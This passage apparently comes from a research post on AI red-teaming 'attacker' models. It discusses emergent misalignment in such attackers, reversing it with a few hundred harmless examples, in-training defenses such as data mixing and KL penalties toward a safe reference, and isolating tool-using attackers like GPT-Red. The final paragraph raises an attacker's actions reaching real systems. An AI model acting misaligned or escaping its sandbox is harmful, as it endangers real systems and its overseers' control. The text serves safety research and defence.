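If the attacker turns out to be misaligned, the misalignment may be reversible. Wang and colleagues restored good behaviour in affected models with a few hundred harmless examples, and OpenAI notes that these examples can be unrelated to the data that caused the misalignment. Their experiments don't show whether an attacker would keep its skill after this.

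Preventing the problem during training would avoid that question. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compared five methods. The best one mixed general instruction-following examples into the training data, selecting them by how differently an aligned and a misaligned model predicted them. The paper also tested a KL penalty that keeps the model close to a safe reference model. Many attackers are already trained with a KL penalty, but the reference is usually the model they started from. If that model had its refusals removed, the penalty keeps the attacker close to an unsafe model.

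An attacker that has tools needs an isolated environment, even if it behaves well in these tests. GPT-Red, for example, can run code in a terminal. Without isolation, an attack meant for a simulated system could reach a real one.
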